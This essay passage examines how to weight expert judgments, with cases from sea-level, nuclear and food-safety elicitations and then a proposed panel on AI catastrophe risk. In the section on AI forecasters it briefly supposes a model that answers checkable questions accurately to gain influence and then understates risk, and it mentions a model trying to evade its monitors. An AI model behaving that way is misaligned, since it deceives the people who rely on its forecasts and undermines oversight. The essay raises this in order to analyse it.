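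Removing groups of seed questions shows how fragile a result is, but the organisers still have to decide which figure to report. It can also make a result look more robust than it is if the answers in different groups have a common cause. For example, a panel might treat mathematics, programming and biology benchmarks as three separate subjects and find that the pooled risk hardly changes when it removes any one of them. If a single jump in AI capability raised all the scores that year, the two remaining subjects would still give nearly all the weight to the people who expected it.

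## How disputed weightings were received in other policy studies

Organisers in other fields have also had to decide which combined figure to report. The fullest public argument has been about how to weight experts' estimates of how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea level by 2100. As with AI, the experts suspect that change could be abrupt, past trends may not predict it, and planners care most about the worst plausible outcome.

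### Thirteen experts on the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, left rapid changes in ice flow out of the sea-level projections in its 2007 report. Bamber and Aspinall tried to fill this gap in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). They invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Each expert estimated how fast each of the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100, giving 5%, 50% and 95% values.

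Bamber and Aspinall set the weights with the Classical Model, using only four seed questions, and acknowledged that more would have been better. With so few questions, luck can change an expert's weight considerably. Suppose one true answer lies above an expert's 95% value and the other three fall in her two middle bins. Her calibration score is 0.48. If a second answer also lies above her 95% value, her score drops to 0.08, and her weight relative to the other experts falls to about a sixth of what it was. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 5% chance that at least two of the four answers will fall outside her 5%–95% range.

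The weighted pool for all three ice sheets had a median of 5.4 millimetres a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 or more. To turn this into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year. Over 90 years that gives

(0.9 + 5.4) / 2 × 90 ≈ 284 millimetres,

which is close to their published median of 29 cm. The same sum with 17.6 gives about 83 cm, and they published a 95% value of 84 cm.

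The weights made a more obvious difference on another question, whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation. With equal weights, the pooled probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012, so in 2010 the choice of weights changed which explanation came out as more likely. In 2018 Bamber put a similar question to a panel of 22. Eighteen of them thought that Greenland's accelerating loss was largely or entirely a response to outside influences such as warming, while opinion on West Antarctica was evenly split. On Greenland, at least, expert opinion moved towards the equal-weight answer.

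### De Vries and van de Wal's objections

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that a weighted average hides how far the experts disagree, though they did not challenge the scoring itself. For West Antarctica, the weighted 95% value was 16.9 millimetres a year, near the top of the individual answers. A few experts with very high estimates happened to have high weights. De Vries and van de Wal thought "we do not know" would have been close to the truth.

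They contrasted the study with a 2014 survey by Horton and colleagues, who invited everyone with more than six peer-reviewed papers on sea level and gave them all equal weight. They pointed out that both ways of treating experts influence the result.

They then reanalysed Bamber and Aspinall's data, weighting every expert equally. The median rose from 29 to 35 cm, but the 95% value dropped from 84 to 53 cm. They also found that a less visible choice mattered, which was the curve used to connect the pooled values. Bamber and Aspinall had to choose this curve because each expert had given only three values per ice sheet, and the experts had no say in its shape.

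| Treatment of the same experts' answers | 95% value for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| Performance weights, Bamber and Aspinall's curves | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, curves that pass exactly through the three values | 117 cm |
| Performance weights, curves with a lower minimum | 70 cm |
| All experts treated as equal | 53 cm |

With the weights held fixed, the choice of curve moves the result by 47 cm, more than the 31 cm between the first and last rows. The choice of curve was therefore also open to dispute, and may have mattered more than the weights.

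The last row also isn't what equal weighting normally produces. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that their critics had in effect averaged the experts' values instead of their distributions. Suppose nine experts give 4 as their 95% value and rule out anything above 5, while a tenth thinks that every value between 20 and 40 is equally likely. If the analyst averages the ten distributions, the pool has a 10% chance of exceeding 20, and its 95% value is 30. If the analyst averages the ten 95% values, the result is 7.5, which barely reflects the tenth expert's warning. Bamber and colleagues tested the critics' approach on the seed questions of 33 panels, and its calibration score fell below 0.05 in 18 of them.

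They also corrected De Vries and van de Wal's claim that the weights were based on the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire included a question about this, but the answers were not used in the weighting.

Bamber and colleagues added that if a panel splits into two schools whose ranges don't overlap, the organisers would normally go back to the experts, because the question may be ambiguous or the experts may know different things. They had seen no such split among their ice-sheet experts. A panel on AI catastrophe might well split this way, and by this rule its organisers should investigate why before they compute any weights.

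The critics, de Vries and van de Wal, narrowed the dispute in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall* (2016). They agreed that experts need validation, accepted that the Classical Model was robust, and conceded that "consensus distribution" had been a poor name for their own method. But they found in the supplement that only five of the 13 experts had a weight worth mentioning, and that some had none. They wrote that if only one expert had been left with any weight, the paper would essentially have presented that person's view, and they thought that even five called for some discussion.

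Their other complaint was that they could not reproduce the pooled figures, including the equally weighted ones, from the published tables. This may have been their own error, because they expected the equally weighted figures to be simple averages of the experts' values, whereas the Classical Model averages distributions, which gives different numbers. But they had asked Bamber and Aspinall for details before publishing and had not got what they needed. Their failure matters because they were specialists in the subject, and one of Cooke's conditions for a rational consensus is that competent reviewers can reproduce the result.

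### Eight of 22, and what the IPCC did

The next study was more careful about procedure. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports on two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London, with 22 experts in total. The organisers sent everyone a description of the method beforehand. On the second day they showed the experts provisional results with both equal and performance weights and invited them to revise their answers, though few did.

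Eight of the 22 experts (36%) received weight, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The share was about the same in 2013. The Classical Model normally uses the cut-off that gives the pool its best score. The organisers instead gave weight to everyone with a calibration score of at least 0.01, partly to keep both workshops well represented. The usual cut-off would have made the 90% range moderately narrower.

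This was a sensible compromise, but it brought a concern for representation into a method that is supposed to reward only accuracy. It also shows that organisers can adjust a technical setting after seeing the scores. This appears to be the ice-sheet study whose weights were so unstable in Cooke's cross-validation.

With 5 °C of warming, the weighted pool's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. Adding other causes brought the 95th percentile for total rise to about 2.4 metres. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider scenarios above two metres, more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's previous report.

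The IPCC used the study but kept it out of its main projections. In the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), the main ranges come from ice-sheet models and cover only processes that the assessment's authors could project with at least medium confidence. They added the weighted pool as a separate test of what less well understood processes might do. Beside it they put a single computer model in which tall Antarctic ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. These are the central ranges (17% to 83%) for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 under very high emissions:

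| Source | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Main projection | 3 to 34 cm |
| Performance-weighted experts | 2 to 56 cm |
| Ice-cliff model | 19 to 53 cm |

The IPCC declined to give a 90% range for total sea-level rise because poorly understood processes could add so much to it. In one chart, it shades the weighted experts' projections lightly to mark low confidence and shows them next to a separate 2020 survey of sea-level specialists.

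The stated reason for this caution was the science of ice, not the weights. The effect was still close to what Morgan recommends, because readers see the weighted pool as one estimate among several and can tell that the methods disagree most about the high end. Presented this way, the pool drew attention to outcomes well above the main range, although it did not set the headline figure.

### Nuclear regulators and the informed community

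Cooke told Nane and Hanea that there had been three generations of nuclear studies. In the first, the American reactor safety study of 1975, the analysts published every expert's raw answers but chose the final distributions in what he called "a rather inscrutable fashion". In the second, analysts recorded the experts' reasons and weighted the experts equally. The third, in which Cooke took part, also measured the experts' performance. Its main project was a 1990s study of nuclear accidents, conducted jointly by the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

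Cooke, who took part, says that the European and American teams went through a "complex mating ritual" before it all worked out, but does not say what they disagreed about. *SEJ applications* (2022), Cooke's list of studies, shows that six of the project's seven reports were numbered by both sponsors, while the seventh, on combining the experts by performance, was prepared for the European Commission alone. The Americans may have accepted the experts' answers without endorsing the weights, or there may be a more mundane explanation, such as the Commission paying for an extra technical volume. A list of titles can't settle which weights produced the joint reports' main results.

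American guidance from the same decade suggests why a regulator might resist performance weights on principle. NUREG/CR-6372, published in 1997, tells analysts how to use experts when estimating earthquake hazards at nuclear sites. It aims to represent the views of the whole informed technical community, and uses a panel to find out what those views are. Cooke and Goossens quote a rule based on this thinking, that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100.

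Suppose four members of such a panel put the chance of a damaging earthquake at 1% and the fifth puts it at 20%. Equal weights give 4.8%. If the fifth member's weight is 1/100, because hardly anyone outside the room agrees with her, the result is 1.2%. If she is the only one to pass the Classical Model's cut-off, the result is 20%. Someone who wants the result to represent the community would reject 20% even if her test scores were superb, because high scores don't make her view more common.

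The regulator's position has practical appeal because a licensing decision has to survive challenges from people who will bring their own experts, and it is easier to defend if it reflects what most qualified people think. But the informed community may be wrong, and this approach cannot detect that. It also requires someone to judge how common each view is, which is hard in a young field with disputed boundaries. On AI, the answer would depend heavily on whether the informed community meant conference authors, safety researchers or company staff.

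### Fine particles and deaths

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency had experts estimate how many deaths fine-particle air pollution causes, and it showed each expert's answer separately. A year later Cooke and colleagues published a study of the same relationship that instead weighted European experts' answers by their performance.

The agency's choice let readers see how much the estimated benefits of cleaner air depended on whom they believed, and nobody had to defend a set of weights. It doesn't show that the agency rejected performance weighting in general, since the agency was among the clients of the 33 Classical Model studies that Colson and Cooke analysed.

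Cooke told Nane and Hanea that John Evans led the European study. Evans had earlier worked on the formaldehyde study of rival biological models that Morgan describes. He has therefore used both approaches, which suggests that the decision to weight experts can depend on the problem and the client as well as on principle.

Comparing the two studies is a poor way to test how regulators respond to weighting. The panels had different members and sponsors, so a difference in their influence could have many causes. Cooke's list highlights the European study but records only its publication. Evidence that an official body changed a rule because of the weighted figure, or refused to use the figure, would be much more useful.

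### Volcanoes, dams and food

Montserrat is the method's longest-running official use, but outsiders can check little of it. In their 2016 reply to de Vries and van de Wal, Bamber and colleagues wrote that the data from the 33 recent studies were online, except those from the continuing work at the Montserrat Volcano Observatory and a new study of foodborne disease for the World Health Organization. Independent analysts therefore could not, at that time, examine the weights in two of the uses that advocates cite most proudly.

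Most public information about the Montserrat elicitations comes from Aspinall, who ran them. He also argued for the method in *A route to more tractable expert advice*, published in *Nature* in 2010. Bamber and Aspinall later cited that article as further evidence that pooled judgments stay stable when organisers repeat the questions. The authorities' long use of the procedure suggests that they found it helpful. In an eruption, though, officials need an answer within days, and they may value a procedure that ends the argument whether or not its weights are right. Their satisfaction also doesn't show how the volcanologists with little weight felt.

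In a 2013 lecture at the University of Bristol, Aspinall described a panel of reservoir engineers who estimated how quickly water erodes the inside of Britain's 2,500 ageing dams. The engineers first rated each other, and these ratings differed greatly from their ranking by measured performance, so some of the most respected engineers must have ranked below less respected colleagues. Complaints would be most likely in a case like this, but the lecture slides mention none. This is weak evidence that nobody complained, because slides are unlikely to record complaints and Aspinall was there to teach the method.

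One of Aspinall's charts shows engineers' estimates of how long the slowest failures take after someone first detects a problem. It includes every engineer's range beside the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools, and Aspinall points out that the engineers fall into "two schools of thought". An advocate of weighting can evidently show disagreement openly. If Bamber and Aspinall had shown their own experts' disagreement as prominently in the main text of their 2013 article, de Vries and van de Wal would have had less to object to.

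Official bodies have gone furthest in adopting the results in food safety. The World Health Organization put its own name in the title of the 2016 estimates of how much of the burden of certain diseases comes from food rather than water, animals or other people. *SEJ applications* also lists a later, similar study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which published it in its own journal in 2021.

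The kind of question these studies asked may explain this easy reception. Health agencies need to divide known illnesses among possible sources, and someone has to estimate the shares where data are missing. An expert who thinks food causes 40% of a disease and one who thinks it causes 60% don't belong to rival groups, and accepting one estimate wouldn't discredit the other expert's work. This explanation is a guess, and because the people who ran these studies also wrote the published accounts, any friction may have gone unreported.

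### What drew objections

The sea-level dispute is the only one of these cases where both sides argued in public, so any comparison has to rely mostly on it. The critics accepted that organisers should test experts. They objected that too few people's views ended up representing the panel, that disagreement went unreported, and that readers could not follow some of the processing steps. Better reporting would have met all three objections without any change to the weights.

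The size of a weighting's effect seems to matter less than whether anyone relies on the figure. Performance weights cut the probability that the ice loss was a long-term trend from 60% to 34%, but de Vries and van de Wal did not address this large change. They focused on the 95% value for sea-level rise, because engineers and governments use such figures to design coastal defences. For an AI panel, the corresponding figure would be the probability of catastrophe.

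Prior consent may have helped inside the 2018 workshops, where the experts knew the method and saw the provisional results, but it binds only the people who give it. De Vries and van de Wal objected as readers of published tables, and no agreement among panel members could have obliged readers to accept the outcome. Cooke's rule that dissenters must show which condition the method violated has the same limit, because a government, company or campaigner that never agreed to the rule can reject the result for any reason.

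The organisers of the 2018 workshops published the experts' answers without names, which spares low scorers embarrassment and still lets others rerun the calculation. But anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the experts who received weight share an employer, a teacher or a favourite model. And removing names protects experts only if readers can't identify them from their answers. Ice-sheet specialists' estimates probably look much alike to an outsider, but on a small AI panel, many readers could guess who had put the risk of extinction above 90%.

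The biggest gap in the record is how the experts who lost influence felt about it. Eight of the 13 in the first sea-level study and 14 of the 22 in the second had little or no weight, and neither article reports their views on this. Most experts left their answers unchanged in 2018, which shows that they stood by their estimates but not that they accepted their weights. Cooke and Goossens report overwhelming support for being measured, but only among experts who had agreed to take part in their studies, and anyone who strongly disliked the idea could have declined. Half of the 26 experts Bamber and Aspinall invited did not complete both surveys, and their article doesn't give the reasons, which may have been only a lack of time.

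## What would make a weighting of AI experts legitimate

An expert whose weight drops to zero and a government that never agreed to the method can both ask why they should accept a weighted figure. The expert wants to know whether the organisers treated her fairly, while the government wants to know whether the figure is likely to be right and whether anyone has to act on it.

A panel can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Organisers who unfairly gave all the weight to a friend might still pick the one member who was right about AI. Assigning the weights by lottery would be fair to the experts but wouldn't improve accuracy. An accurate figure from a fair procedure still doesn't oblige a company to stop training a model.

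### What a track record can show an outsider

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls it extremely unpromising for her to try to settle the question herself, because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts that she might use instead: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their ratings and credentials, their interests, and their track records, which he thinks may be the best evidence.

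Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's track record without knowing the field, because a claim she can't assess at one time can be obvious to her later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether that was true, but on the day anyone in the street will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the person has real knowledge, without learning any astronomy.

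Seed questions let outsiders judge a panel of experts by their track records. An official who can't follow an argument about deceptive AI can still check an expert's forecast of a benchmark score against the result. But an astronomer's record on eclipses justifies trusting her about future eclipses because she predicts them by the same method. No expert has a comparable record on AI catastrophes, since nobody has made a series of claims about them that outsiders could later check, and nobody would be alive to check a prediction of human extinction if it came true.

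Goldman also describes an indirect route, in which experts with proven records vouch for others. For example, a forecaster with an excellent record on AI benchmarks might vouch for a theorist of sudden change. This helps only if skill at forecasting benchmarks makes someone a good judge of that theory, which the camps also disagree about. Goldman says track records provide "no algorithm" for settling every dispute between experts.

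### Rating an opponent without assuming she is wrong

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) is about how to respond when someone you consider an equally good judge disagrees with you. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and each of you is confident that a different horse won. Elga argues that you shouldn't treat the disagreement itself as evidence that your friend is the worse judge. If you were 70% confident of being right each time this happened, then after 50 disagreements you would be more than 99% sure that you had been right more often than she had, without either of you having checked any results.

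Elga says that when you disagree with someone, you should set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely each of you would be to get it right. You can consider the circumstances, such as hot weather that you know muddles the other person's thinking. A sceptic breaks this rule by giving an expert less weight because the sceptic finds a 20% risk of catastrophe absurd. A worried expert also breaks it by deciding that the superforecasters can't have understood the subject because their estimates are so low.

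Elga's view allows you to favor your own answer when the other person's seems absurd. If you work out that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you can trust your own figure, because you would have expected beforehand that an answer you found crazy would probably be wrong. You lose that reason if she finds your answer just as crazy and each of you has sometimes been right in past disagreements of this kind. The camps on AI risk often find each other's figures absurd, and none of their disagreements about catastrophe has been settled.

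Whether an AI seed question is independent in Elga's sense depends on how closely it is connected to the main dispute. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, withholding treatment from dying infants and the place of rights in ethics. Even setting aside their disagreement about abortion itself, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about so many related questions.

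AI risk is similarly tangled up with other disputed questions, but some of those have answers that both sides have to accept. METR, for example, can publish a time horizon that sceptics and worried experts can both read, whereas no measurement will settle whether people have souls. The answer to a seed question can therefore be independent of the dispute about catastrophe, but its relevance usually depends on that dispute. An expert who predicts sudden change thinks, as part of her theory, that smooth benchmark trends give no evidence about it. An organiser who weights her by her benchmark forecasts has already rejected that part of her theory.

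Seed questions on a subject far from AI, such as archaeology, would be neutral because no camp in the AI debate has a stake in the answers. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half-jokingly, that someone who wants to know which economists to trust should find those who believed in pre-Clovis settlement of the Americas when archaeologists still considered it a fringe idea. Economists who judged that evidence well might also judge economic evidence well. But *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that people can be experts in many areas and systematically wrong in another, so a good record in archaeology is weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

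A regulator with no view of her own could still follow Elga's advice by writing down, before seeing any scores, how much a good record should raise her trust. Suppose she starts evenly split between two experts and decides that a much better record would move her to 60% in favour of the better scorer, a weight of 1.5 to one. On the invented panel of three, the Classical Model gave the generalist about 2,000 times the theorist's weight when the questions were about institutions. It is hard to imagine an impartial person agreeing in advance that ten questions about budgets and treaties should count for that much in a dispute about AI catastrophe.

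### Engineers who already know the answers

Fairness to the experts looks easier to achieve. If everyone answers the same questions under rules they accepted, the procedure meets Cooke's condition that nobody prejudges an expert. But experts are not supposed to know the answers to seed questions, and people who work at AI companies sometimes will. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to go public, which some OpenAI staff could have known. Benchmark questions have the same weakness, since an engineer may have seen the scores of her company's unreleased model.

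The Classical Model would reward her for this. In the earlier example, stating 40, 50 and 60 earned an information score of about 1.1. An engineer who has seen the result and states 59, 60 and 61 gets about 3.2. If she has inside knowledge of half the seeds and answers the rest like everyone else, her average is about 2.2. She then gets nearly twice the weight of a colleague with the same calibration score, even though her judgment is no better.

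Some inside knowledge does bear on the danger, though. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model try to evade its monitors knows something the panel needs to hear. Excluding company staff would lose that knowledge, so it makes more sense for them to tell the whole panel what they know, as far as their employers allow, and for organisers to avoid seed questions about any member's own company. Organisers could also use official figures that the government hasn't published yet, such as national statistics on electricity use, which an engineer has no early access to. Such figures are a common source of seeds in Classical Model studies, according to Research Outreach. But these questions are further from the subject of AI risk.

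Company staff also have a financial stake. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may be because companies pay for research on drugs they expect to do well, but a patient would be foolish to ignore it. The sums in AI are very large. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a report that Anthropic's seven founders cashed out nearly $2 billion when the company went public in November.

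A financial stake in an AI company could push someone's estimate of risk in either direction. A shareholder might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. The same page lists a warning from an OpenAI board member that an AI takeover of society could be months away. Organisers therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by raising every company estimate.

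People outside AI companies have interests too. Goldman describes how a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and organisations that study AI catastrophe depend on donors who fear one. Seed scores won't expose any of these biases, because nobody can score the answers on catastrophe. A simple safeguard is to publish the pooled figure with and without the experts who have a financial stake. If the two figures are close, readers have little reason to worry about these conflicts of interest.

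### Advice and authority

David Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that expertise doesn't give anyone a right to rule, so accurate weights and a fair procedure still wouldn't give the best experts that right. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and he calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It makes sense to defer to a doctor who knows more than you do, but her right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent.

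Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another source for political authority. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. "Qualified" excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. Even if the pope communicates directly with God, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine can't justify coercing them.

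Estlund applied this to economists in a 2006 debate with Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Knowledgeable people may share other traits that distort their judgment. Researchers can control for the traits they know about, such as race and class, but it is reasonable to suspect others. Accurate forecasters of AI might likewise share a temperament or political outlook that nobody has measured. A citizen could reasonably distrust them for that reason, even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

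In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", at least when it is accurate. He adds that Estlund's standard comes close to a circular defence of democracy. This objection has some force, since much depends on which views count as qualified, and Estlund leaves that list open. But Caplan's reply helps only people who can show that they know best, and no group has shown this about AI catastrophe.

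Most of Estlund's argument doesn't apply to a panel that only gives advice. A panel that tells a minister the risk is 3% has to be reliable, but it doesn't need authority, because the minister is free to ignore it. Estlund does say, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that experts with a power of review over laws would be bossing people, though he accepts that some bosses are legitimate.

A panel's advice can become binding without any change in its methods. Suppose a law banned large training runs whenever the panel's figure was above 1%. In the earlier calculation with one superforecaster and one AI expert, the pooled risk was above or below 1% depending on who passed the cut-off. Whoever wrote the seed questions could therefore in effect decide whether companies may train their models. This can happen in a milder form without a law, because a minister who can't assess the figure, and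 fears blame for ignoring something that looks scientific, may follow it every time.

Estlund's theory suggests how a weighted figure could become binding. A jailer is obliged to carry out a jury's verdict even when it is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth and people with very different views can accept them. A legislature could similarly adopt a weighting rule, which would get its authority from the vote. The legislature would still have to show publicly that the weights improve judgments about catastrophe, and the near-zero correlations in the XPT don't show this. Legislators would also have to set the 1% limit themselves, since no forecasting record qualifies anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear.

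### AI systems on the panel

By mid-2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as top humans, so a panel that weighted purely by accuracy would have to admit them. One main source of evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated from data series and questions taken from prediction platforms. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

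The other source is a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
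| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026. A non-significant result doesn't prove equality, but any remaining gap was much smaller than a year earlier. The best individual humans were still ahead in the summer, when professionals took the top four places. Only the best bots came this close, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

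Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also objects that many questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the problems decision-makers face. It suspects that the systems copy market prices, because the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices that model was shown.

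The objection about the old baseline is good. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. But Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts and also finds near-parity. Good Judgment cites Metaculus to support its claim that professionals have won every competition "by a large margin", which doesn't fit the spring or summer results.

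The evidence on whether AI forecasters merely copy market prices is mixed. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market, while superforecasters did better. Good Judgment gives the example of a rate cut in September 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but moving from 90% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.01. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A system that merely copied prices couldn't do that, though people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

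A panel on AI risk would also ask for conditional forecasts, which AI systems may be worse at. Regulators want to know how likely a catastrophe is if they adopt a given rule. Alexander reports that in November 2026 the experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. He also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

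Copying would matter even if the copied forecasts were accurate, because Goldman shows that agreement between experts adds evidence only if they are partly independent. When X and Y both accept a claim H, the strength of the evidence is

When experts X and Y both accept a hypothesis H, the strength of their combined evidence for H is [P(X accepts H | H true) / P(X accepts H | H false)] × [P(Y accepts H | X does, H true) / P(Y accepts H | X does, H false)]. The first ratio is the evidence from X's acceptance, and the second is what Y's acceptance adds once we know X's.

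If Y repeats X, the second fraction is 1, and Y adds nothing. If one forecaster's opinion favours a claim by three to one, three independent forecasters of that quality would together favour it by 27 to one, but three who copy each other would favour it by only three to one. Alexander notes that AI forecasters are usually a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software around it. Ten systems from ten start-ups may therefore depend on two or three models, but the Classical Model would give each of the ten its own weight.

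AI systems also have a conflict of interest like the engineers'. A company whose products face regulation could train its model to give low estimates of risk. If the theory of the treacherous turn is right, a model whose goals conflict with people's might do the same without being told to. It would answer the seed questions accurately to gain influence, then understate the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can check that estimate. No one has shown that current forecasting systems do this, but a good score on the seed questions would not be evidence against it.

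Organisers who refuse to give AI systems any weight for these reasons accept that accuracy alone doesn't justify influence. They should explain why they treat people with shares in AI companies differently. A reasonable compromise is to print the AI systems' estimates in a separate column with no weight, and to let human members use and challenge the systems' reasoning.

### Rules to settle before anyone is scored

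Cooke already asks experts to consent before they know their scores. For AI, that consent should also cover what officials may do with the result, because someone might accept a weight of zero in a research exercise but not in a figure that triggers a ban. The organisers should also publish the reasons people gave for declining to join, and their names if they agree. Otherwise the objection of a theorist who stays away because she thinks the seed questions are irrelevant goes unrecorded, and the panel looks more united than the field is.

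A body without a stake in the result should choose the seed questions, but it is hard to find one that also knows the subject. AI companies, safety organisations and forecasting firms could all gain or lose from the result, while a national statistics office would struggle to write good questions about AI. The rival camps could instead propose questions on subjects fixed in advance, and the statistics office could pick the final set at random, keep it secret until everyone had answered, and then publish it.

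The report should print the unweighted result beside the weighted one, along with statements from members who disagree. But an official with several figures can pick the one that suits her, so she should have to say beforehand which one she will use, and explain publicly if she later uses another.

The weights should also apply only to some questions. Cooke says that methods like his are meant to "quantify uncertainty, not to remove it from the decision process". Weights from benchmark seeds are reasonable for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, because those questions closely resemble the seeds. The weights should expire soon, since the order of experts and superforecasters on some AI questions reversed between 2022 and 2026. A newspaper that quoted a weighted figure for extinction by 2100 would probably leave out any warning printed beside it, so the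 organisers could agree at the start not to calculate that figure.
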